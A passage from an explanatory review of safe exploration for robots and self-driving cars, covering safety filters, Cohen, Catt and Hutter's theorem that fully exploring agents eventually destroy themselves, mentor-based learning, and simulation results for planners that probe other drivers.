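The prediction builds on a method from *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021). The planner uses a scenario tree, like that of Hu and Fisac, and checks at each point whether the filter would intervene. Where it would, the planner adds a condition similar to a barrier function, so that its plan already includes the emergency manoeuvre and the time lost to it. This makes the planner more likely to choose a gentler probe that the filter won't need to interrupt.

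The original version assumed that other drivers ignore the robot car, which would make probing pointless. Its simulations used the recorded paths of real road users, which couldn't change in response to the car. The 2023 version lets the predicted reactions depend on what the car does.

### Learning behind a filter

Oh and colleagues proved that a filter need not stop a learner from discovering the best behaviour, a long-standing worry among engineers. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every action that would leave the largest safe set, and only those. If training starts inside that set, the learner stays safe throughout, and an algorithm that would find the best policy without a filter will also find it with one. Used with the same filter, the resulting policy collects as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

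They tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal among four pillars, or race round a circle inside a square wall. A filter that predicted what would happen if the car took each action and then stopped allowed no violations in any of the five training runs on either task. A filter based on a neural network's estimate of $V$ allowed some violations, but fewer than two methods without a filter. One of those methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (a CMDP method), had the most violations on the goal task. The filtered cars ended with at least as much reward as the others. On the circle task, the car with the stopping filter also learned faster, probably because it spent no time on attempts that ended at the wall.

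The pillars and walls were always in the same places. The theorem also holds only if the probabilities of what happens next stay the same over time, and people who learn from being probed change those probabilities. If drivers become more aggressive, a filter built on last year's limits will allow nudges that are no longer safe.

A filter can also hide a learner's mistakes from it. If a robot proposes a dangerous move and the filter quietly substitutes a safe one, the robot may keep proposing the same move. Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025), in *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, penalise the learner each time the filter changes its move. Their robot maps an area full of obstacles and normally earns a point for every new square it discovers. When the filter intervenes, the robot loses one point and earns nothing for any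 squares discovered on that step.

They trained policies with four reward schemes, each with and without this penalty, and tested them in 100 simulated areas. The policies trained with the penalty generally needed fewer interventions. A four-legged robot then used the best policy to map small laboratory arenas with blocks as obstacles.

This arrangement penalizes interventions but prohibits collisions. The learner can accept the one-point penalty for an intervention if the rest of the task makes it worthwhile. For a car that probes, such a penalty would discourage nudges that end in emergency braking, and it would still work if the designer got its size slightly wrong. The experiments involved only stationary obstacles, so they didn't test whether an emergency stop would startle anyone nearby.

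All these filters rely on advance knowledge of which situations are dangerous. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that must learn this as it explores. The robot starts in a small area known to be safe and measures danger, such as the slope of the ground. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate an upper and a lower bound on the danger at places the robot hasn't visited. The robot enters only places where the upper bound is below the safety limit.

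The method can expand the safe area because it assumes that danger changes gradually. Suppose the limit is 4, the upper bound on danger at a known place is 3, and danger rises by at most 2 per metre. Everywhere within half a metre of that place is then also safe. To extend the area towards its goal, the robot explores actively from inside it, taking measurements at safe places near the edge where it will learn most about the places beyond.

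In the strictest version of the method, a new place must meet two further conditions. The robot must be able to return from it to the area already known to be safe, even if it slips on the way. Every place it might end up while trying to get there must also be safe. Shinde and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that ignored such slips.

| Simulated task | Violations, earlier method | Violations, Safe Stochastic Explorer |
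|---|---|---|
| Moving on a grid | 65% | 0% |
| Moving freely | 49.8% | 6.8% |
| Pushing unknown objects | 50.9% | 0–3.6% |

On the grid, the robot's moves took it to the intended place only 35 per cent of the time, but it reached its goal in all 80 trials. The other two tasks used a looser version that didn't guarantee a way back. In the last task, a robot arm had to push through a row of identical-looking containers without tipping any by more than about 18 degrees, although some were much heavier or less stable than others. A real arm later did the same with crisp tubes weighted with rocks, in two layouts, and knocked none over.

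The robot sometimes got stuck because it couldn't find anywhere else that was certain to be safe. Shinde and colleagues tried a version that accepts slightly less certainty each time this happens. When the robot could move freely, this version raised its success rate from 70 to 88 per cent, but also raised its violations from 6.8 to 9.9 per cent. A designer who wants the robot to finish its job will be tempted to use this version, which again gives up some safety, this time for progress.

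The method suits containers better than people. A container that tips a little under a light push will probably tip only a little more under a slightly harder one, so the robot can stop in time. But a driver may ignore a car that comes within 23 metres and brake hard when it comes within 22. The robot also has no record of gentle probes that a stranger has already tolerated, so it has no starting point.

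## The case for learning without probing people

A penalty or a limit works only if someone knows what is dangerous. A designer can penalize crashes heavily, but the learner still has to find out which of its actions cause them. A filter can block dangerous actions from the start, but only if its designers already know how people might react. If the learner has to find this out by experimenting on people, it runs its first experiments when it understands people least. Some researchers therefore want it to learn from a mentor, in an imagined world, or in a place where its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

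The main theoretical argument for this view comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act optimally will also eventually destroy or incapacitate itself.

### Trying everything

Their agent never restarts, and it begins with almost no knowledge of its world. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ of a policy $\pi$ after the history $h_t$ is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from then on, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ is the value of the best possible policy from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate,

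$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\left[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0$$

with probability one. In one respect this is a low standard, because both values start from wherever the agent has ended up. A robot lying in a ravine with broken wheels counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. But the standard has to hold in every environment, including ones where an action that has always gone badly will go brilliantly next time.

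Suppose a robot car has cut sharply in front of other cars 50 times and earned a low reward each time. In one possible world consistent with everything the car has seen, the 51st attempt brings the highest reward forever. The car can't rule this world out, and to be optimal there it has to cut in again. If the 51st attempt also goes badly, the same argument applies to the 52nd. Cohen and colleagues use this reasoning to prove what they call the Try Everything Lemma: if a situation keeps recurring, the agent will respond to it with every policy a computer could follow, for any number of steps in a row, infinitely often. Penalties don't prevent this, because no number of them proves that the next attempt will go badly.

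Some of the things the agent tries will be dangerous. If a sequence of actions destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the probability that it survives $n$ separate attempts is at most

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The agent can escape this only if the opportunities to destroy itself stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call that outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent with no way of destroying itself must have lost most of its abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means to do so.

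The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's history, not only the destruction mentioned in the title. The event could be the car injuring a pedestrian, for example. An asymptotically optimal car would eventually injure one unless it lost every opportunity to do so.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-perfect rewards forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An agent that found such a course could stop exploring. The assumption is mild, and every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time tries everything even without it. Almost the same result holds under a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall approach zero.

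The theorem is less informative about agents with finite tasks, because it describes what happens in the limit. Suppose each attempt at some manoeuvre has a 0.003 probability of causing a crash, like the nudge in the merging example. A car that makes 100 attempts has a 26 per cent chance of crashing at least once, and one that makes 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance. The theorem guarantees that the attempts will continue without end but sets no deadline for any of them, so a car scrapped after ten years might not have made even one. A fleet that pools its experience and passes it on to later models comes closer to the theorem's conditions, since its learning has no planned end.

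A car with a finite task doesn't need to be asymptotically optimal either. Its designers would be happy with a car that merges well and never learns whether ramming people would earn it more reward. They can also rule out absurd possibilities in advance, which the agent in the theorem can't do.

An agent that explores only when it expects to gain more than it loses may stop before it has tried everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first, but may start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it never will. At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Trying again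 would then lower its expected value to at most 0.46, so it gives up. The agent may miss a large amount of reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable.

Hu and Fisac's planner works in much the same way, probing a driver only when the driver's response would change what the planner does next. The theorem shows that a learner can't both guarantee that it will find the best behaviour in any world and stay safe while it looks, but it doesn't rule out every probe. A learner that gives up the guarantee must decide which experiments are worth the risk, so it needs to know something about danger before it starts.

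### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a mentor should do the exploring, such as a pilot for a flying robot or a surgeon for a surgical one. Their agent, Mentee, usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but sometimes lets the mentor act. The more information it expects to gain from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Sadigh and colleagues' car instead used information gain to decide when to nudge a driver. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In the long run, it collects at least as much reward as the mentor.

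In an experiment, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random among the safe squares. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7 per cent of steps. It collected more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own estimates, it can still walk into a danger that the mentor never showed it.

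In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine how often such an agent has to ask. They measure success by the probability that the agent gets through every step without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose a road has thousands of short stretches, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and knowing which action is safe on one stretch doesn't help on the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess on most stretches, and the small dangers from its wrong guesses eventually add up to a catastrophe.

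The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent can then become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. To do this, it keeps a list $X$ of situations in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, along with what the mentor did in each. When it is about to take action $\tilde{a}$ in a new situation $s_t$, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor took that action. It asks for help if

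$$\min_{(s,a) \in X:\ a = \tilde{a}} \lVert s_t - s \rVert > \varepsilon$$

where $\lVert s_t - s \rVert$ is the distance between the two situations and $\varepsilon$ is the threshold for calling a situation unfamiliar. The method assumes that an action which is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also required it to earn a high reward. They illustrate the difficulty with the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It can't learn by trial and error, because its first error is permanent, but it can solve the problem by asking a mentor once. They prove that an agent using the same rule can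 approach its mentor's average reward while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as a failure, whereas it would count as a success under asymptotic optimality.

The share falls very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. In the 2025 proof, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows in proportion to

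$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where $n$ is how many numbers describe the situation. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent would ask if the constant of proportionality were 1. In steps of a tenth of a second, a million steps take about 28 hours and a billion take about three years.

| Numbers describing the situation | Asks over a million steps | Asks over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
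| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

Describing the positions and velocities of even three cars on a flat road takes twelve numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect way to tell familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, which nobody has.

A more serious limitation for probing is that both proofs assume the agent can observe everything that matters about its situation. An attentive driver and a distracted one can look identical to a robot car. The car would then measure a distance of zero from a situation it knows and go ahead without asking. Even if it did ask, the mentor might not know whether the driver was paying attention, and might edge forward to find out. The mentor would then be running the same probe on the driver, though with more experience of other drivers. The car also needs a safe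 way to wait for the answer, which it may not have at highway speed.

### Learning from imagined mistakes

A person can also warn a robot about dangers it has never encountered. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes DeepMind's ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical behaviours for a person to score before the robot acts. Earlier methods relied on people judging what a robot had already done, so it had to do something dangerous before anyone could object.

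It starts with a model of how the world responds to the robot's actions, trained on random movements or safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- behaviour whose score it is least sure of
- behaviour it expects to score well, which exposes rewards it has wrongly learned to give
- behaviour it expects to score badly, which teaches it about danger
- behaviour unlike anything it has generated before

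The person's scores train a model of the reward, and the robot uses both models to plan its actions. In one simulated task, an agent trained from a starting point far from a trap, then had to reach a goal without entering the trap. Its crash rate fell from about 90 per cent to zero as the number of scored examples grew, while agents trained with earlier methods kept crashing in most runs. Programs gave the scores in place of people. Leike and Reddy left environments with other agents to future work.

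A more recent system, *SafeDojo* (2026), trains robot arms in generated video. Each arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A second network, called a world model, predicts the video that would follow from each proposed movement. One component scores the predicted frames for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability that the arm will touch an obstacle. Training then uses the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty for contact. This method caused nine crashes in the merging example before it found the right penalty, but in SafeDojo the equivalent mistakes happen only in generated video.

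The researchers tested the trained policies on real robot arms in five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms. A box was in the way each time, and every method had ten attempts per task. The table compares SafeDojo with four of the alternatives.

| Method | Finished the task | Finished without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Copying safe demonstrations only | 20% | 10% |
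| The same policy with a barrier-function filter | 18% | 16% |
| Self-adjusting penalty, no world model | 40% | 36% |
| World model, no penalty for contact | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

The robot that trained in a world model without a penalty often finished the task, but usually hit the box. This suggests that training in a world model makes a robot more capable, but that the robot also needs a safety signal to learn to act safely. SafeDojo's lead was smaller in simulation, where it finished safely 53 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the best alternative. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places not used in training, the two were level at about 50 per cent. Fifty attempts per method on the real robots are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

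SafeDojo also had to learn what a collision looks like. For each group of four simulated tasks, the researchers supplied 750 recorded runs with collisions and 750 without. The real robots contributed only collision-free demonstrations, 50 for each task. This arrangement is attractive when the obstacle is a box, because a standard physics simulator can produce any number of collisions. The safety component learned to detect only whether contact occurred, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow, and it ignores near misses.

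### Real practice with resets

Some of what an agent learns in simulation doesn't work in reality. In Xiao, Xie and colleagues' (2026) *ENPIRE*, three AI coding agents wrote programs for a robot that had to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but only one succeeded on a real robot, where friction and the block's movements were less predictable. Xiao and colleagues therefore let robots practise on real objects, but kept the consequences of their mistakes small.

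The coding agents first set up each task with human guidance. They defined hard limits on the robot's positions and movements, wrote a test for success, and programmed a routine that returns everything to its starting place. If the robot exceeds a limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. The grippers can't squeeze beyond a set force, so a bad contact stalls the robot before anything breaks. The coding agents then improved the robot's policy without human help by running trials and rewriting the training program.

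The system reached a 99 per cent success rate on tasks such as putting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries allowed in each attempt. Eight two-armed stations working in parallel learned to insert pins in about 40 minutes, while one station took more than an hour and a half. Nobody watched over the trials, so the system relied on the limits instead of a supervisor.

ENPIRE avoids the dilemma in Cohen and colleagues' theorem by making mistakes reversible. A robot that drops a pin can pick it up and try again. No routine can undo a mistake with a person, who may stay injured or remember the encounter. The limits on the robot's own movements also can't prevent someone from jumping back into a hot soldering iron.

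### Where people's reactions come from

None of the experiments on these substitutes involved a person reacting to a robot, which leads to the main objection to learning without probing. A simulator can compute how a box will fall because the same physics applies to every box, but nobody has equations for what a driver will do when a car edges into her lane. Unless someone has already observed drivers in that position, a simulator or world model's prediction of her reaction is a guess. The robot car that only watched in Wang and colleagues' simulation had this problem, because its records never showed the driver behind with room to speed up. On this view, learning in imagination only postpones the need to probe people, because someone has to probe them before the simulator can be built.

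One reply is that a robot could learn from the probes people already make. Human drivers edge into one another's lanes all day, and a camera above a busy slip road could record thousands of these nudges and the reactions to them, including hard braking and the occasional crash, without adding any risk. Such recordings could also reduce the need for a mentor. Plaut and colleagues expect that their agent wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation if it started with a set of existing data.

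Researchers can get other reactions from volunteers. The ten drivers in Chen and colleagues' simulator and the 29 people whom Kirschner and colleagues' robot arm approached all knew they were in an experiment. Unlike a stranger in the next lane, volunteers can agree to the risk and stop when they like. In a simulator, they can also face probes that would be too dangerous on a road.

Passive recordings can mislead a robot, however, because people choose whom to nudge. In the merging example, 30 per cent of drivers are distracted. Suppose human drivers can often tell, and nudge 90 per cent of attentive drivers but only 10 per cent of distracted ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded nudges would then involve a distracted driver, and about one in 2,200 of all recorded nudges would end in a crash. A robot car that learned from these recordings but nudged everyone would crash once in 333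 merges. Its designers would have to record what the human drivers were looking at as well as what they did, or use volunteers to provide examples of the cases that people avoid.

A car can build much of its reaction model from recordings and volunteers, which show how attentive and distracted drivers tend to react. But it can't learn from them which kind of driver is in the next lane, so it has to judge that from signs visible at a distance, such as which way the driver's head is turned. If those signs are inconclusive, a car that isn't allowed to probe has to wait for a clear gap.

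## Whether probing adds danger or removes it

A robot car that can't tell what kind of driver it faces can wait, guess or probe. Probing is usually more dangerous than waiting but may be much less dangerous than guessing, so whether it adds danger depends on what the car would have done instead. The experimental results are mixed. Hu and Fisac's probing planners had few collisions, while Chen and colleagues' car had many near misses when a full bonus for information led it to push in at close range. A fair test has to compare probing and non-probing planners in the same situations and include at least one planner that will wait.

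### Five planners on one slip road

Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, ran such a test on a simulated merge. Five planners each merged 600 times. In half the runs the other driver was cautious and slowed down when the robot car came near, and in the other half the driver was aggressive and sped up.

The worst-case planner assumed that the other driver would do whatever was worst for the robot car. The other four planners used scenario trees. One predicted that she would carry on as she was, and another allowed for her reactions but did not try to learn what kind of driver she was. The remaining two probed, one with an added reward for information (explicit) and one without (implicit).

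| Planner | Closest approach | Time to merge | Merged in front | Hardest acceleration or braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4.13 m | 5.85 s | 1.0% | 3.39 m/s² |
| Tree, ignores reactions | 1.99 m | 5.22 s | 4.6% | 2.21 m/s² |
| Tree, allows for reactions | 2.67 m | 4.93 s | 24.6% | 1.02 m/s² |
| Explicit probing | 3.11 m | 4.62 s | 47.3% | 1.52 m/s² |
| Implicit probing | 3.02 m | 4.65 s | 43.0% | 0.93 m/s² |

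No planner crashed in any run. The probing cars merged sooner than the other cars that used trees, and kept more distance. This is surprising for the explicit planner, because its reward for information favored getting close to a driver the car was unsure of. The car probably learned early that a cautious driver would yield, and could then pull in with room to spare.

The worst-case planner kept the greatest distance and took about 1.2 seconds longer than the probing planners. It also accelerated or braked the hardest, which could endanger a vehicle behind.

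Qi and colleagues then trained a neural network to choose between three of the planners from moment to moment. The network used implicit probing on only 1.4 per cent of steps, yet its car merged in front in 44.8 per cent of runs, slightly more often than a car that used the implicit planner throughout. The closest approach of the network's car averaged 3.24 metres. The benefit of probing seems to come from a few moments, so a designer could forbid it the rest of the time and lose very little.

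These results favour probing, but the simulated driver followed the same rule that the reaction-aware planners used to predict her. Because nobody crashed, safety can be compared only by distances.

### Beliefs at two levels

In February 2026, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu published a planner that probes under a limit on risk. As *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* describes, its belief has two levels: a probability for each intent, such as yielding, and within each intent a probability for each mode, or way of carrying it out. After each observation, the car updates the probability $b_i$ of intent $i$:

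$$b_i \leftarrow \frac{b_i L_i}{\sum_j b_j L_j}, \qquad L_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\ell_{i,k}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the probability of mode $k$ if the intent is $i$, and $\ell_{i,k}$ is the probability, under that mode, of the movement the car has just observed. The car then updates the modes within each intent in the same way.

As an invented example, suppose the car assigns equal probability to the other driver yielding and pushing ahead. If she yields, it expects her to slow gradually with probability 0.8 and brake suddenly with probability 0.2. It then detects a sharp drop in her speed, which has a probability of 0.1 if she is slowing gradually, 0.9 if she is braking suddenly and 0.05 if she is pushing ahead. The probability that she is yielding rises to 0.84. If she is yielding, the probability that she is braking suddenly rises from 0.2 to 0.69, which means a higher estimated risk to anyone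 behind her.

To choose an action, the car minimises the sum of a probing term and an influence term:

$$\lambda_H\,\mathbb{E}\left[H(b', w')\right] + D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is a weight $\lambda_H$ times the entropy that the car expects to remain in both levels of its belief after the action. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would reward the car for staying unsure, but its text describes the version given here.) In the second term, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probability distribution of the car's own predicted motion is from a target distribution that the designers associate with cooperative traffic. This term steers the car towards behaviour that should encourage people to cooperate, but it doesn't measure whether they do.

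A CVaR limit restricts the probes. For each mode, the car simulates 100 futures, averages the cost of the worst five and rejects the action if this average is above a threshold. The limit accounts only for reactions that appear in the sample. If a driver reacts dangerously once in a thousand encounters, 100 simulated futures will miss that reaction about nine times in ten.

The last step of the algorithm weakens the limit further. The car finds an acceptable action for each mode separately, then averages these actions, weighted by the modes' probabilities. But the average of two safe actions can be dangerous. If the car can safely either speed up and merge ahead of a driver or slow down and merge behind her, the average may keep it alongside her.

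The planner still did well in simulation. Chakravarty and colleagues compared it with three others in 500 lane merges and 500 crossings of a junction without signals. The first, Wang, Lyu and Dolan's 2023 method, probes a following driver to learn her preferred speed. The second, by Gadginmath and colleagues, probes to learn which of several reactions to expect. The third, CC-MPC, limits risk but doesn't probe.

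| Planner | Merges completed | Time | Gap | Crossings completed | Time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 probing method | 82% | 6.80 s | 9.54 m | 78% | 8.02 s | 6.20 m |
| CC-MPC, no probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 9.84 m | 84% | 5.78 s | 6.80 m |
| Gadginmath and colleagues | 92% | 5.25 s | 8.10 m | 88% | 6.80 s | 6.10 m |
| February 2026 planner | 96% | 2.03 s | 7.60 m | 94% | 4.14 s | 5.70 m |

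The non-probing planner completed more manoeuvres than the 2023 probing method, and completed them faster, so probing alone was not enough to make a planner better. The February planner beat both but left the smallest gaps. Chakravarty and colleagues argue that these gaps are deliberate and safe because the CVaR limit constrains the worst outcomes. But in Qi and colleagues' test, the probing cars left larger gaps than the other cars that used scenario trees, so probing doesn't always bring cars closer together.

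Probing helped least in dense traffic moving at very high speed, where the car had little opportunity to probe and a mistake would do the most damage. The planner sometimes misread aggressive drivers in this traffic and committed to unsafe paths, and some of these runs ended in crashes.

### Completing a manoeuvre and avoiding harm

The success rates in this comparison don't show which planner was safest. A run counts as a failure if the car crashes or never completes the manoeuvre, and Chakravarty and colleagues don't report the two separately. The February planner failed in 20 of its 500 merges and CC-MPC in 65. CC-MPC could still have been the safer of the two if most of its failures were cars still waiting for a gap and most of the February planner's were crashes.

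An unfinished merge can also be dangerous, since a car that stops at the end of a slip road may be hit from behind. But it is a different kind of failure from driving into someone, so researchers need to count the two separately. The tests of the next planner from two of the same researchers make this possible.

### A safety margin that shrinks with confidence

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, published in November, argue that a car should keep further away from a driver it doesn't understand. (The first author is not the Wang who led the 2023 study.) Their planner describes the driver's hidden state by a single number that runs from cooperative to aggressive. The car keeps an estimate of this number, along with a variance $\sigma^2$ that measures how uncertain the estimate is. It converts the variance into a score called clarity:

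$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

Clarity is 1 when the car is certain and approaches 0 as its uncertainty grows. It affects the plan in two ways. The planner adds a cost proportional to $1 - \text{clarity}$, which gives the car a reason to probe. It also calculates the clearance it expects in the worst 5 per cent of cases, and requires the average of these to be at least

$$m_0 + k\sigma^2$$

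where $m_0$ is the basic safety margin and $k$ sets how much wider it becomes when the car is unsure.

Suppose that $m_0$ is 1 metre, $k$ is 2 metres, the variance starts at 1, and each reaction the car observes adds 1 to $1/\sigma^2$.

| Reactions observed | Variance | Clarity | Gain in clarity | Required margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | – | 3.0 m |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 2.0 m |
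| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 1.7 m |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.5 m |

The first reaction raises clarity by more than the next two together. The car therefore has less reason to probe as it learns, and it needs no rule for when to stop. Meanwhile the margin narrows, so the car can complete the merge.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the car will give up for information. Compared with the best plan that ignores information, the chosen plan can cost at most

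$$\lambda\,(1 - \text{clarity})$$

more, apart from errors in solving the equations. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the probing term. At a clarity of 0.5 the car can sacrifice up to half of $\lambda$, and at 0.9 only a tenth. But the cost in this proof combines slow driving with violations of the safety margin. The margin is a soft constraint, so the car may pay for information partly by coming closer than it should.

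The design also assumes that the car's confidence is justified. If the variance falls while the estimate is wrong, the car will narrow its margin around a driver it has misjudged. In Ji and colleagues' simulated crowds, probing reduced the robot's uncertainty much more than its error. When that happens, a margin based on uncertainty becomes too small.

### Comparison with earlier planners

Wang and colleagues tested five planners, each in 500 merges and 500 crossings, and reported crashes separately. RA-MPPI limits risk but doesn't probe or estimate the driver's style. AIG-MPC is based on the 2018 planner by Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, and ID-SMPC on Hu and Fisac's implicit method. D-MPPI is a 2024 planner that also learns how other drivers behave by probing them.

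| Planner | Probes | Merges completed | Merges with a crash | Crossings completed | Crossings with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 planner | Yes | 94.6% | 1.2% | 93.2% | 1.4% |
| D-MPPI | Yes | 92.6% | 1.4% | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| ID-SMPC | Yes | 91.4% | 1.6% | 90.4% | 1.6% |
| AIG-MPC | Yes | 86.6% | 3.0% | 84.4% | 3.2% |
| RA-MPPI | No | 85.6% | 3.2% | 82.6% | 3.8% |

Over both scenarios, the November planner crashed 13 times in 1,000 runs and RA-MPPI 35 times. This difference is unlikely to be chance, and it supports the view that probing can remove danger. However, AIG-MPC probed and still crashed 31 times, so the method of probing mattered about as much as whether the car probed at all. The comparison with RA-MPPI also can't separate the effect of probing from that of having any estimate of the driver's style, because RA-MPPI neither probed nor made such an estimate.

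The November planner's lead over the other recent probing planners is much weaker. It crashed one time fewer than D-MPPI in each scenario, but D-MPPI finished sooner in both. Wang and colleagues had tuned the other three competing planners for these tests but ran D-MPPI with the settings from its original paper. They did not include the February planner, whose reported success rates of 96 and 94 per cent are slightly higher than the November planner's. The two sets of figures come from tests with different simulated drivers, so they don't show which planner is better.

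The merges also give a reason to be careful with Qi and colleagues' distances, since a planner that usually keeps further away may still crash more often. RA-MPPI had the largest clearance in its worst cases, at 2.09 metres, but crashed more often than any other planner.

### What probing bought and what it cost

The most useful evidence comes from an ablation study, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Wang and colleagues ran 2,880 simulations of merges and crossings, varying how uncertain the car was at the start, how well it could see, how strict its CVaR limit was and how aggressive the other driver was. They compared the full planner with three simpler versions. The first treated its best guess as the truth, the second kept a fixed risk limit and didn't probe, and the third probed without the adaptive limit. The "Neither" column gives the runs left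 after subtracting completed manoeuvres and crashes.

| Version | Completed | Crashed | Neither | Average time | Final clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 16.0% | 5.01 s | 0.61 |
| Fixed limit, no probing | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% | 7.92 s | 0.58 |
| Probing, no adaptive limit | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 6.21 s | 0.72 |
| Probing and adaptive limit | 92.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 5.63 s | 0.85 |

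Both views of probing are partly right. The full planner crashed less often than a car that guesses (0.9 per cent against 5.6), but more often than a car that holds to a fixed limit and often waits. The fixed-limit car had the lowest crash rate of all, but it was also the slowest and ended with the least clarity about the other driver. This counts against the argument that a car must identify drivers to be safe around them.

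Probing saved time and increased the number of completed manoeuvres. In 1,000 attempts, the full planner would complete 62 more manoeuvres than the fixed limit and save about 38 minutes in total, but it would have four more crashes. That is less than 10 minutes saved for each extra crash. In the calculation based on the value of a statistical life, an average merging crash was equivalent to 580 hours of delay. Even if every unfinished manoeuvre wasted a further hour, the full planner would save only about 16 hours per extra crash, so by that calculation the fixed limit would be much the better choice.

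The trade-off could differ on real roads. Real cars crash far less often than these simulated ones, so the extra danger from probing might be smaller too. The simulation also does not measure the harm that an unfinished manoeuvre might cause.

The comparison also rests on few crashes. Wang and colleagues don't give the number of runs for each version. If the four versions shared the 2,880 runs equally, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 per cent is only about three crashes, which could easily be chance. The difference between 0.5 and 2.1 per cent is about 12 crashes and probably isn't chance. But they don't say whether the version without the adaptive limit had a fixed one instead, so it is unclear how much of that increase came from the probing itself.

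A designer could also choose a looser fixed limit, which would let the car finish sooner but crash more often. To show that probing gives a better trade-off, researchers would have to loosen the fixed limit until the car crashed as often as it does with the full planner, then compare how many manoeuvres the car completed under each and how fast. The published averages don't allow this comparison.

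### What simulations with two cars leave out

Qi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both simulated one robot car and one other driver, with nobody following that driver. If she brakes hard when probed and avoids a collision, the run counts as safe, even though in traffic a vehicle behind might have hit her. A planner that waits is less likely to cause such a crash, so leaving these crashes out of the crash rates probably favours probing.

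*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extended probing to a three-lane highway with 8 to 20 other vehicles. Its planner considers up to five of them at a time. In one run, the robot car moved slightly towards the next lane, and the driver there accelerated to close the gap. The robot car inferred that the driver was aggressive, waited for the other car to pass and then changed lanes. In a simulated roundabout, the robot car drove another lap when a driver wouldn't let it reach its exit.

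These examples show that a car can back off after an unwelcome response. But Zhu and colleagues report only how fast the planner solves its equations, not collision rates. In their model, the other vehicles also respond only to the robot car, so a van would not slow down when the driver ahead of it braked. Adding more cars to a simulation doesn't reveal the danger to third parties unless those cars also react to one another.

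Each run in these studies also starts afresh, so no driver remembers being probed. A planner therefore gets the same score whether its probes leave people calm or unwilling to let a robot car in again.

### Tests with people

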